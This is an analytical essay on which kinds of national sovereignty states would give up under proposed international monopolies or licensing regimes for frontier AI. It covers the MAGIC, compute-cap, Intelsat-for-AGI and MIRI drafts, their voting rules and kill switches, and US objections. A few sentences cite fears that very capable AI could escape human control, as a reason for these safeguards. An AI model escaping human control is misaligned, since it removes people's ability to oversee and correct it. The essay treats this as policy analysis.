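# Which Kinds of Sovereignty an International Monopoly on Frontier AI Would Take from States

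## What sovereignty means, and what an international AI monopoly is

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. An international monopoly on it is a proposed arrangement in which several states set up one body, and only that body may develop these systems or license others to do so. A common objection is that this would end national sovereignty. Whether that is right depends on what sovereignty is, which scholars of international relations have disputed for decades.

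According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, the core meaning of the word is supreme authority within a territory, and the system of sovereign states developed over a long period that culminated in the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. In the familiar picture, each state rules alone inside its borders, other states recognise it, and it can control what happens on its land. These three features go together in that picture, so a state that loses one seems to lose them all.

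The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001) that the model has never described many of the entities that people regard as states. He also thought it was wrong to call the model Westphalian. The signatories of the 1648 Peace of Westphalia set rules for religious practice inside the German principalities, and they gave the Swedish crown German lands as fiefs of the Holy Roman Empire, a medieval arrangement. The principle that outsiders should stay out of a state's internal affairs came more than a century later, from the jurists Emmerich de Vattel and Christian Wolff.

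### Four kinds of sovereignty

Krasner found four different things that people mean by the word.

*International legal sovereignty* is recognition by other states as a legally independent state, with the right to make treaties. *Westphalian sovereignty* is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's own institutions. Krasner later renamed it Vattelian sovereignty, but the older name has stuck. *Domestic sovereignty* is the structure of authority within a state and its ability to regulate what happens there. It concerned the classic theorists Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who wrote amid religious wars and wanted a single authority that everyone would accept. *Interdependence sovereignty* is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders, such as goods, money, people, ideas and diseases.

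Krasner called sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", citing states that had one kind and lacked another. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its own borders, so it had almost no interdependence sovereignty. It could still keep its Westphalian sovereignty, provided that no outsider tried to shape its domestic institutions. The example shows, more as a matter of logic than of history, that a state can collapse without being ruled from outside.

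The Soviet satellites in Eastern Europe are a better documented case. Poland was a recognised state throughout the Cold War and signed treaties, but a Soviet marshal served for a time as its defence minister. *The Hole in the Whole* (Krasner 2004) reports that Soviet officers headed eight of the twenty sections in its Ministry of Internal Security. Poland therefore had international legal sovereignty but not Westphalian sovereignty. Conversely, from the 1950s to the 1970s the People's Republic of China governed its territory effectively and kept outsiders out, but lacked the recognition that would normally follow.

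Members of the European Union have full recognition but have given up part of their Westphalian sovereignty. European Court of Justice rulings take effect directly in their legal systems and override national law. In some fields, such as trade policy, a qualified majority of governments can adopt a policy that binds those that voted against it. The Europeans accepted these limits by signing treaties, whereas the Somali case resulted from weakness and the Polish one from Soviet force. Advocates of an AI monopoly also want states to join by treaty.

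### Authority and control

These examples involve two kinds of loss, the loss of authority and the loss of control. Authority is the recognised right to decide. Control is the ability to make a decision take effect, with or without that right. A government may have an undisputed right to ban a drug but be unable to keep it out of the country.

Krasner used this distinction to sort his four kinds of sovereignty, as Keohane (2010) explains in *Stephen Krasner*. International legal sovereignty is entirely a matter of authority, since it concerns which governments others accept as entitled to govern and make agreements. Interdependence sovereignty is entirely a matter of control, since people worry that globalisation has left states unable to police their borders but accept their right to do so. Domestic sovereignty involves both, because a government needs subjects who accept its right to rule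 and the means to rule them. Losing control in one of these areas can lead to losing it in another. In Krasner's example, a state that cannot stop drugs at the border will probably struggle to regulate their use inside the country.

Westphalian sovereignty also concerns authority, but it fits that category less neatly because Krasner defines it as the exclusion of outside authority in fact as well as in law. Moscow always maintained that the communist governments of Eastern Europe reflected domestic preferences, so on paper no foreign power ruled Poland. A state can lose its Westphalian sovereignty without any change to its constitution. Working out what a treaty takes from states therefore requires asking both who gains the right to decide and who could decide in practice.

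The legal question matters in practice because, as Keohane points out, power without authority takes a lot of resources to exercise and is hard to sustain. He notes that Soviet power declined suddenly once people under it began to challenge its authority.

### Using one kind to give up another

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, declared in the Wimbledon case of 1923 that the right to make treaties is part of sovereignty. The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) describes the contrasting case of protected states, which were under the formal protection of a stronger state. They usually had no capacity to make treaties, and the protecting state made them on their behalf. A state that loses international legal sovereignty is in roughly the same position. It can no longer make its own agreements, including one to end an earlier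 agreement.

In Krasner's account, the central mechanism is that a state can use its legal sovereignty, the right to make treaties, to give up some of its Westphalian sovereignty. He holds that legal sovereignty is compatible with any agreement the state was not coerced into. His standard case is the founding treaties of the European Union, in which governments freely agreed to create a court above their own courts. Individuals do something similar when they use their freedom of contract to take on duties they cannot drop at will.

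States can also lose autonomy in other ways. Krasner distinguishes four routes by whether the arrangement leaves anyone worse off than before and whether one side's conduct depends on what the other side does.

| Route | Is anyone made worse off? | Does one side's conduct depend on the other's? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convention | No | No | Human rights accords |
| Contract | No | Yes | Loans that give creditors a hold on a state's finances |
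| Coercion | Yes | Yes | Sanctions against South Africa over apartheid |
| Imposition | Yes | No | Communist governments in Eastern Europe after the Second World War |

In a convention, each government makes a pledge about its own conduct, and a breach by one signatory gives the others no particular reason to stop complying. In a contract, each side gives something up only because the other does, so if one stops complying, the other would rather stop too. Coercion and imposition lie on a continuum, depending on how much harm the target would suffer by refusing. A target of coercion can refuse and accept the harm, while a target of imposition is too weak to refuse.

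A state's signature on a treaty does not show which of these has happened. Krasner borrows the idea of "go it alone" power from the political scientist Lloyd Gruber. A strong state has this power when it can act by itself in a way that makes the status quo impossible to keep. The weaker state is then better off signing than refusing, but still worse off than before anyone proposed a treaty. Krasner counts this as coercion. The Balkan states in 1878 are a related case. Their would-be rulers wanted unconditional recognition, but the great powers offered it only with guarantees for religious minorities. The rulers accepted because the alternative was no recognition.

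No authority above states can enforce a bargain between them, so Krasner argues in his later article that a signed bargain survives only while everyone able to upset it believes they have no better alternative. He thinks the European Union has met that condition. The minority guarantees mostly failed it, because the great powers could not easily withdraw recognition from a state once they had granted it, which left its rulers little reason to keep their promises to minorities.

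### When a treaty costs a state its autonomy

A useful definition of lost sovereignty cannot count every limit on what a state may do, because almost every treaty imposes some. Krasner holds that a treaty leaves autonomy intact if it only obliges a state to change some part of its foreign policy, or if it changes a domestic policy and has no other consequences. In his view, a contract breaches autonomy if it subjects domestic institutions or personnel to external influence, or if it creates institutions that transcend national boundaries.

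His best illustrations are loans. A government that only promises to repay a loan has accepted an obligation but given up no authority. Renaissance bankers lent to monarchs on those terms, charged high interest for the risk, and often lost their money. Nineteenth-century borrowers could get cheaper credit by giving lenders some authority over their finances, because a promise to repay was worth more when someone else could enforce it. When the Ottoman Empire was close to default in 1881, it handed part of its revenue, including the salt and tobacco monopolies, to a separate administration under the bondholders' control, which had more than eight thousand employees by 1912. The Ottomans stayed in charge of their foreign relations, but foreigners were collecting taxes inside the empire.

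Krasner's test gives clear answers in extreme cases but not in intermediate ones. In 1897, after losing a war with Turkey, Greece accepted a Control Commission on which each major power had a representative. The commission chose which revenues would go toward the war indemnity and the foreign debt, and had absolute control over them. One member of the Greek parliament argued that this suspended the country's independence, and by Krasner's test Greece had plainly lost autonomy in that field. But Krasner also lists the Greek loan of 1832, in which the government pledged to spend its receipts on interest and repayment before anything else. Taken alone, that pledge looks like a promise about policy, which by his own rule should not count as a loss of autonomy.

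The word "influence" is part of the trouble, because it is broad enough to include a critical report by a foreign expert. His definition of Westphalian sovereignty refers to outside *authority*, and the test works better on that reading. A treaty has only changed a policy if the state's own officials and courts apply the rule, but the state has given up autonomy in that area, however small, if an outside body decides how the rule applies inside the state.

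Human rights agreements show how much it matters who decides whether a government has complied. By 1987 the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments and the United States only six. Moscow gave up very little autonomy by ratifying them, since most had weak monitoring or none. The European Convention on Human Rights is similar in much of its substance, but it has a court whose judgments bind its members, and under the Convention Belgium and Germany changed how they detain people.

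### Is loss of control a loss of sovereignty?

Some scholars reject part of this scheme. In *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, a review of Krasner's 1999 book on the subject, Philpott (2001) argues that interdependence sovereignty is not sovereignty at all, because it involves "mere power, not constitutional authority". He thinks writers in the 1970s and 1980s confused the two when they announced the end of sovereignty because money and information were flowing freely across borders. On this view, a government that cannot control its exchange rate still has its constitutional authority.

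For the British scholar Alan James, in *A response to Kurtulus* (2002), constitutional independence separates sovereign from non-sovereign states. On this view, as Philpott reports it, sovereignty is either present or absent, with no degrees in between. States can bind themselves by treaty, as citizens do by contract, and remain sovereign. James's earlier survey of the literature, in *The Practice of Sovereign Statehood in Contemporary International Society* (1999), describes a rival usage in which sovereignty resembles a bundle of separable rights, and the bundle persists when a state gives some of them away.

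If James's definition is right, the objection that an AI monopoly would end national sovereignty is false for any member that keeps its own constitution. But this conclusion is not very informative, because by the same definition the Ottoman Empire lost no sovereignty when foreign bondholders began to collect its taxes. A minister deciding whether to sign something similar will want to know more than whether the state would still exist afterwards.

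A better reply to the objection is to record authority and control separately, without settling whether both count as sovereignty. Philpott more or less accepts this. He says the scheme will not win everyone's endorsement, including his own, but calls it as thorough and useful as any that scholars have offered, because states do have some of the four kinds and lack others. Krasner may not have been much attached to the disputed category, since his 2004 article lists only three elements and omits interdependence sovereignty. The category is worth keeping for AI, whatever one calls it, because a state can lose control of the AI services its citizens use without any foreign body acquiring authority over that state.

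Philpott's criticism of Krasner's evidence is more serious. Krasner claimed in *Sovereignty* (1999) that leaders have usually honoured international legal sovereignty but have treated the Westphalian kind much more provisionally. Philpott answers that the book lists many violations but never compares them with the ordinary years in which states ran their own schools, taxes and armies without interference. Krasner partly concedes the point in a 2001 article, where he admits that he picked many of his cases because they showed a breach, and turns to the major peace treaties as a fairer sample. Those treaties all contain breaches, but peace treaties are where one would expect to find them. So the four kinds of sovereignty work well as a vocabulary, but the claim that breaches are routine still needs a count of how often they happen.

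Philpott also thinks Krasner misses that the rules of sovereignty define who the players are, even when states break them. Krasner replies that moving a bishop in a straight line means that the game is no longer chess, whereas states break the rules of sovereignty all the time and the game goes on. Philpott prefers a comparison with sandlot basketball, where players foul constantly but could not foul at all without rules. He argues that some changes alter the rules themselves, and that the founding of the European Coal and Steel Community, which grew into the European Union, changed the structure of authority far more than another American intervention in Latin America did. Creating a body with sole rights over frontier AI might be a change of that size.

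### The two forms of an AI monopoly

Proposals for an AI monopoly come in two basic forms. In one, the international body is the sole developer. It trains frontier systems with its own researchers, chips and data centres, and its member states forbid anyone else on their territory to train them. In the other, the body is a licensing authority and trains nothing itself. Companies or governments apply to it before they train a frontier system, and it can attach safety conditions or refuse. Some proposals mix the two.

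Either form needs a way to define which AI systems the rules cover. The usual way is a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Either form also needs a way to find out who is training what, which would probably involve inspecting data centres and tracking advanced chips. Finally, it has to guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because they are files that can easily be sent across borders, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

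The main reason for proposing an international AI monopoly is the race between developers. A company that pauses to test a system may lose its place to a competitor, and a government that holds its companies back may lose ground to a rival power. Each may therefore go faster than it thinks safe, and no state can fix this with its own laws, which stop at its borders. People who fear that very capable AI could escape human control, or help someone build weapons, add that a single developer or a few licensed ones are easier to watch than dozens. There is also a political motive, since a country that reached such systems first might dominate the rest, whereas a shared project would give the others a stake and a vote. Critics answer that a monopoly concentrates the same power in one place and removes the competitors who might catch its mistakes.

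Krasner's test separates a monopoly from milder agreements. If each state promises to ban training above a threshold and enforces the ban with its own inspectors and courts, it changes its policy but keeps its autonomy, even though the ban could be very expensive for a country with a large AI industry. If a company instead needs a licence from an international body, or the body's inspectors have a right to enter its data centre, an outside authority is deciding matters inside the state, and the state has given up some Westphalian sovereignty. A licensing monopoly takes this sovereignty by design. A sole developer also takes it once its rules or inspectors reach into members' territory, and it could hardly enforce its monopoly otherwise.

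Which of the four routes a state would take into the monopoly depends largely on what happens to states that refuse. If they can carry on as before, joining is a contract. If the leading members control the supply of advanced chips and cut off everyone outside, refusing states can't carry on as before, and a government that joins for that reason has, in Krasner's terms, given in to coercion.

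## What draft treaties for an AI monopoly would take from states

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an early version of an AI monopoly. One highly secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI, and every country that signed the treaty would outlaw training elsewhere above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP. Another 2023 paper, *Taking control*, paired the same consortium with a global cap on training and presented it as the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the work people do.

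Each government would enforce the ban by ordering cloud companies on its territory to block any training run over the limit. Most AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs no new monitoring system, because cloud companies already track the size of the runs they host. By Krasner's test, this part of MAGIC only changes a policy, because a member's own legislature writes the ban and its own officials enforce it.

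Verification is harder to classify. Signatories would check each other's enforcement, which Hausenloy and colleagues compare with proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. The AI agency's inspectors might need physical access to data centres. Krasner's *Recognition organized hypocrisy once again* says a state loses autonomy when outsiders make decisions for it, not when they only influence it. By that standard, a member loses no autonomy by sending other governments a yearly report, but it does lose some if it can't turn inspectors away, because someone else then decides who enters a building on its territory.

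Hausenloy and colleagues did not include a voting rule. MAGIC's members might pool their authority, taking votes that could bind a state that voted against, or they might delegate it to whoever manages the facility. A member might not know what the facility was working on. Many countries would join the ban but few would take part in the research, and the consortium would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Its scientists would sign secrecy agreements and could be imprisoned for breaking them, though the proposal doesn't specify whose courts would try them. In return, members would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to start with scientific breakthroughs such as new medicines. A small country would therefore give up a right to build frontier AI that it might never have used, and would receive research results without a guaranteed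 vote.

Members would refuse to export advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out and to signatories that broke the rules.

### A ban that could grow into a monopoly

Miotti's draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) begins as little more than a ban. Each state would prohibit civilian and military AI above 10^24 FLOP and regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP under its own law. States would report the locations of their large concentrations of advanced chips. They would accept that independent evaluators need some way to investigate inside their borders, but would only have to negotiate the terms in good faith. They would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choosing, so no court could rule against a state that had not accepted its jurisdiction. When it ratified the treaty,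 a state would change much of its technology and defence policy without giving any outsider the right to make decisions inside its borders.

That would change with Article VI, in which the parties promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency. The agency would verify compliance, do its own research on very powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. It could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. By adjusting the thresholds, the agency could change what members' laws have to prohibit, so members would have delegated part of their authority over their own industries. If the agency also built systems that everyone else had promised not to build, the ban would have become a monopoly with the agency as sole developer.

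Miotti also wants a yearly conference of the parties in Geneva to review the thresholds, but he doesn't say whether the conference or the agency would make the final decision. A government would want to settle that before signing, because it would have a seat at the conference but might not have one in the agency.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a more detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The main text argues for the design, and an appendix gives a draft treaty in plain English. The two texts differ on points that matter for sovereignty, and MacAskill expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

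AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, whatever their expertise. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and eventually build superintelligence. Its nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the semiconductor supply chain. Other governments and very large companies could join later.

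The main clauses touch different kinds of sovereignty, and some of them would give members control that they lack today.

| Clause | Sovereignty it touches | Authority or control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members need approval and oversight to train above 10^27 FLOP | Westphalian | Authority |
| Data centres spread over the founding members | Domestic | Control, which host states gain |
| Kill switches for the leaders of all founding members | Domestic and Westphalian, mainly of the US | Control, and authority if the treaty grants a right to use them |
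| Encrypted weights split among the founders | Domestic, mainly of the US | Control |
| Only members can buy frontier chips | Interdependence and domestic, of non-members | Control |
| No AI-related trade for states "not in good standing" | Interdependence, and international legal if a state signs to escape | Control first, then authority |
| A promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty | Westphalian, on the most natural reading | Authority, with little means of enforcement |

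In the main text's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The treaty text would still let them train AI above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and they accepted oversight to check that the new system could not do much to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MAGIC, so it would apply to far fewer developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence, gives an estimate in its *Summary* (2026) of about 30 models above even 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

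Approval is a licence, so by Krasner's test every member gives up some Westphalian sovereignty, but the loss would be very uneven. The treaty requires a two-thirds vote only for listed major decisions. Licences and changes to the compute threshold are not listed, so a simple majority would decide them, and the US would hold 52% of the votes. It could refuse a licence to a Korean company, or lower the threshold to catch smaller Korean runs, without any other member's support. The other members together could not refuse a licence to an American company if the US government wanted the run to go ahead. Enforcement needs a two-thirds vote, which the US could block.

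MacAskill wants to offset this with physical safeguards. Half the project's data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries. A government has some control over a data centre on its soil whatever the treaty provides, because it can send in the police. The leaders of all founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the US tried to take over the project after creating AGI. He leaves open whether one founder could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand's prime minister could shut down machines in Virginia, a greater power than any vote New Zealand would have. The US would lose some control over facilities on its own territory. An American president could likewise shut down a site in Japan.

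The project would also encrypt the model weights, if this proves technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This is a strong check on releasing a model but probably a weaker one afterwards, because the project has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run the model. From then on, the other founders depend on nobody making a copy.

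The appended treaty requires the computing power to be split half and half by location, but it omits the kill switches and the split weights. A government that signed it as written would accept an American majority without the devices MacAskill designed to restrain that majority.

Members would also gain the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip, or anything better. This right is a benefit only if other countries can't buy the chips. Hausenloy and colleagues noted in 2023 that most commercial buyers anywhere in the world could purchase such chips, and that nobody tracked them. The clause would limit those purchases to members. A country outside the treaty would keep the legal right to run its own AI services, but it might not have the hardware to do so.

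International legal sovereignty comes up directly only in the case of Taiwan. Taiwan is central to making AI chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. The treaty text invites it to join later as "Chinese Taipei" and opens membership to "economic areas", so Taiwan could join without other members having to recognise it as a state. But only countries can vote, so whether Taiwan had a vote would depend on whether it counts as a country, which the treaty text avoids settling.

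### Who would win the votes

Votes would be allocated by equity, or ownership shares in the project. The US would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would share 15%, a little under 2% each if split evenly. MacAskill reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to later members, including companies, which would get profits but no votes.

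The US could settle most questions by itself, because most need only a simple majority. The treaty's list of major decisions, which need two-thirds, is fairly long:

- which company builds the AI, and whether it gets the intellectual property
- what constraints apply to the AI's goals and values
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- which applicants to reject, and which non-members are in good standing
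- how to enforce the rules
- whether to amend the treaty.

If all the equity carried votes, the US would need 14.7 more percentage points to pass a major decision. The other founders have 15, so the nine together could pass one with a third of a point to spare. If one founder of average size refused, the US would have to find support among later investors or the holders of the reserved shares.

But companies can't vote, and MacAskill doesn't specify whether their shares count towards the total. He is also unclear about whether the reserved 10% carries votes. Votes follow equity, which suggests it does, but he lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many holders of these shares would not be members. If only voting shares count, the US position depends on both points.

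| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | US share of the votes | Two-thirds alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | Yes | 52/100 = 52.0% | No |
| Governments | No | 52/90 = 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

The US has 52 points, two-thirds of 78, so it can pass major decisions alone as long as the voting shares total 78 points or fewer. If the reserved shares count, the total starts at 77, and the US would fall below two-thirds once other governments had bought more than one point. If they don't count, other governments would have to buy more than eleven.

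Companies may be unlikely to buy nearly all of the 23%, but the US would start above two-thirds if unsold shares don't count either, because nobody will have bought any on the first day. It could then choose the company, amend the treaty and turn away the governments whose purchases would take it below two-thirds.

MacAskill's main text prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision, so any four founders could block one however many shares the US had. The appended treaty omits this rule. That may be an oversight, since MacAskill argues in the main text that American power is meaningfully constrained on the most important decisions, but the treaty text alone doesn't guarantee those constraints.

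### What members would gain

Under the founders' rule, the US could no longer decide alone when to release an AI system that American companies had built, half of it on American soil. The whole scheme depends on this substantial concession. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the US runs the project from day to day.

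This would give the other founders a vote over AI they do not build. Four of them could hold up a model's release, or insist on constraints that stop the AI from being loyal to any single country, which is MacAskill's example. They would also gain some control over AI that crosses their borders. A government can already ban an AI service at home, but the ban is hard to enforce if a developer elsewhere has published the weights for anyone to download. A vote on whether to publish the weights might be more useful to that government than border enforcement. The state gives up authority and in return gets some control, which it can exercise only with other governments.

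Later members would have much less say. They could buy votes but would have no part in the founders' rule, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board of governors. Later members would still have to ask permission to train above the threshold.

MacAskill thinks the US would join partly for the money, the chips and the foreign researchers. He also lists threats other countries could make, such as withholding chipmaking machines, selling them to China instead, closing their markets to American AI or even striking data centres. In Krasner's terms, countries that carried out such threats would be coercing the US, because they would leave it worse off than it is now. MacAskill suggests the threats might not need to be very credible, because the US would be giving up so little.

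### States outside the project

A country could stay out and remain "in good standing" if it had verifiably not tried to train AI above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission, and had not launched cyberattacks or taken other aggressive action against members. In return, it would get a fraction of the profits, the chance to buy access to the project's AI models, trade in AI products, and a share of what the draft calls "newly-valuable resources".

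Most states could meet the training condition by doing nothing, since they have no company that could attempt such a run. For them this looks like a policy commitment and takes away no autonomy. But they must meet the condition "verifiably", and MacAskill does not specify whether a country's own regulator or the project's inspectors would check. If the regulator can certify compliance, no outsider decides anything inside the country, but if the project insists on sending inspectors, a non-member would admit outside authority without getting a say in how the project uses it. The project could also decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country is in good standing, and the draft provides no appeal. The condition about aggressive action is broad enough that a country could lose its standing over a dispute unrelated to AI.

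These countries would also get a promise that nobody will use AI to violate any country's national sovereignty or to persecute people on its own soil. MacAskill does not define sovereignty, and how much the promise rules out depends on the definition. If it means international recognition, members would give up little, since states can withdraw recognition without AI. If it means the Westphalian kind, members could not use AI to take over a foreign ministry's computers and dictate its decisions, which is a much larger concession. If it includes interdependence sovereignty, the project might break its promise by selling a service that some government could not keep out.

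The promise would be weakest against the US, the member best able to break it, because the enforcement rule would let the US block any action against itself. Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI might even become a de facto world government, and the promise would then be one of the few protections outsiders had.

### States cut off from AI trade

Countries that fail to meet the conditions would lose all of this and the sovereignty promise, and members would stop any AI-related trade with them. The promise covers "any country's national sovereignty", but MacAskill lists it among the benefits that countries not in good standing do not receive. An excluded state might still benefit if members kept the promise, but it would have no right to hold them to it.

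Whether this is coercion depends partly on the starting point, since a target of coercion, in Krasner's sense, ends up worse off than before. If members only kept newly invented products to themselves, an excluded country would be no worse off. But the clause covers *any* AI-related trade, including the chips and AI services that countries already import, and losing these would leave a country worse off. MacAskill also wants supplier countries outside the project to promise not to sell to states that are not in good standing, so excluded states would have trouble finding another seller. He intends exclusion to pressure states that don't want to join into meeting at least minimal safety standards.

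Even on the narrower reading, where members keep only their new inventions from outsiders, the problem would remain if those inventions made members much richer and better armed. Krasner counts such "go it alone" power as coercion, because an excluded state could no longer keep its original position.

An excluded state that refuses to give in keeps its recognition, its treaty-making power and its own institutions, but it loses control over what crosses its borders because other countries have decided what it can buy. A state that gives in loses more. It loses Westphalian sovereignty because it has to ask permission before training above the threshold. On Krasner's account, the treaty would also breach its legal sovereignty because it signed under coercion, even though other states would still recognise it as independent.

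MacAskill could reply that countries can easily escape the pressure, since they only have to stop training frontier AI and refrain from attacking members. Almost every state already meets the training condition, so the pressure would fall on the few that could train at that scale and wanted to, most obviously China. MacAskill invites China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the US would refuse to accept it as one. If an unsafe training run anywhere endangers everyone, pressure on those few states looks more like sanctions against a dangerous neighbour than a grab for their sovereignty. That may justify the pressure, but I don't think it makes it any less coercive in Krasner's sense.

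Germany and the Netherlands would be founders of the project, but the European Union, which decides their trade policy, would only be invited to join later. The two countries might therefore be unable to promise a complete halt to AI trade without the Union's consent.

### Other recent proposals

Since MacAskill's plan appeared, most new proposals have favoured bans or inspection over a shared project. The most detailed plan of that kind, MIRI's, slightly predates his. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set it out in full in November 2025, and MIRI summarised it article by article in May 2026. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, so nobody would have a monopoly there. Below that, it would create a licensing scheme in which any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and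 Chinese inspectors on site, and a technical body could pause the run if its findings alarmed it.

MIRI's draft treaty would reach much further into members' territory than MacAskill's. Signatories would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. That much hardware cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The technical body would also control or ban some research, including work on more efficient AI chips. If a French university needed an American and a Chinese inspector to approve its experiment, that would clearly count as outside authority under Krasner's test.

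Only the US and China would sit on the Executive Council at first, and it would act by unanimity. Since neither could outvote the other, neither would pool any authority, although both would admit inspectors. Other signatories would be subject to decisions on which they had no vote. They would get smaller rights, such as posts in the division that sets the research rules and the power to request short-notice inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on this work, gives a technical body with staff from certain signatory countries as an example of a verification authority, and treats the choice of authority as a political matter as well as a security one.

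Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition of the US and China could get nearly every other state to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and, where rewards fail, imposing economic sanctions. The agreement allows for trade restrictions and, as a last resort, cyber or military strikes against any state or group that tries to build superintelligence, member or not. A member would keep the legal right to withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to cooperate with any steps the others took to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, which might be its main reason for leaving.

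Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* also favours prohibition. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reported that in September 2026, 22 signatories including Germany, Spain and the European Commission backed a global body modelled on the IAEA. The body would set standards, allow verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds, but it would not slow development or take it over. The US, China, the UK, France and Italy did not sign. The loss of Westphalian sovereignty for the signatories depends on the verification rules, which they have yet to write.

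The idea of a shared developer still comes up in the AI industry. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, the head of OpenAI described to staff a possible future in which the main AI labs channel their research through an international consortium that supplies models to participating nations, though he reportedly prefers an oversight body like the IAEA.

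Other proposals would give countries influence without asking them to accept a foreign licence. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should require safety testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. Each would use authority it already has over its own market, and together they might gain more control over the AI that reaches their citizens.

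*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that governments and private investors around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. Foreign governments would vote as shareholders and continue to regulate AI products at home. As a last resort, they might seize any of the companies' data centres on their territory if the US broke its commitments. They would not have to promise to stop training their own models, so they would keep all of their Westphalian sovereignty.

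Their position would be less secure than a treaty vote in one respect, because it would depend on the host country respecting foreigners' property. The US government could still forbid the company to deploy a model or shut down its development. In the version with a single leading company, Bostrom also suggests that cooperating governments could restrict competitors' access to advanced chips. A state that wanted to build its own frontier AI would then keep the full right to do so but might not be able to get the chips it needed.

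## Government objections, and the dependence most states already have

No government has yet had to decide on a treaty like MAGIC or MacAskill's project. Since 2025, governments have argued at the United Nations about much weaker arrangements, mainly a scientific panel on AI and a yearly discussion of AI governance, neither of which can license or forbid anything. Their arguments give some idea of how they would respond to an AI monopoly. A government that rejects a discussion forum would surely reject a licensing body, but one that welcomes the forum might still reject the licensing body.

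### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the US totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Sources differ on his exact words. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) has him rejecting "centralized control in global governance of AI". A news report from the same week, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, has "centralized control and global governance", which is broader because governments can agree on common rules without a central body. Kratsios stated the broader position in New Delhi five months later, when he said "We totally reject global governance of AI."

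He told the Council that the benefits of AI would come through free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the independence of nations. Too much regulation, he argued, encourages centralisation, slows innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest. He also dismissed "so-called existential risk", the danger that AI could destroy humanity, as an ideological fixation. Many people propose a monopoly because of that danger.

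In his New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) objects on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that countries should not join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This leaves very little room for a treaty, since any international body with the power to decide something takes that decision away from its members, and one without such power is symbolic. Taken literally, the objection would also count against the international inspections of chemical plants that the US has accepted for decades.

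The administration repeated its position several times in 2026. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the US rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. He said Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people," according to As News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). (The administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas MacAskill's plan uses it to mean AI far beyond human ability.) In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

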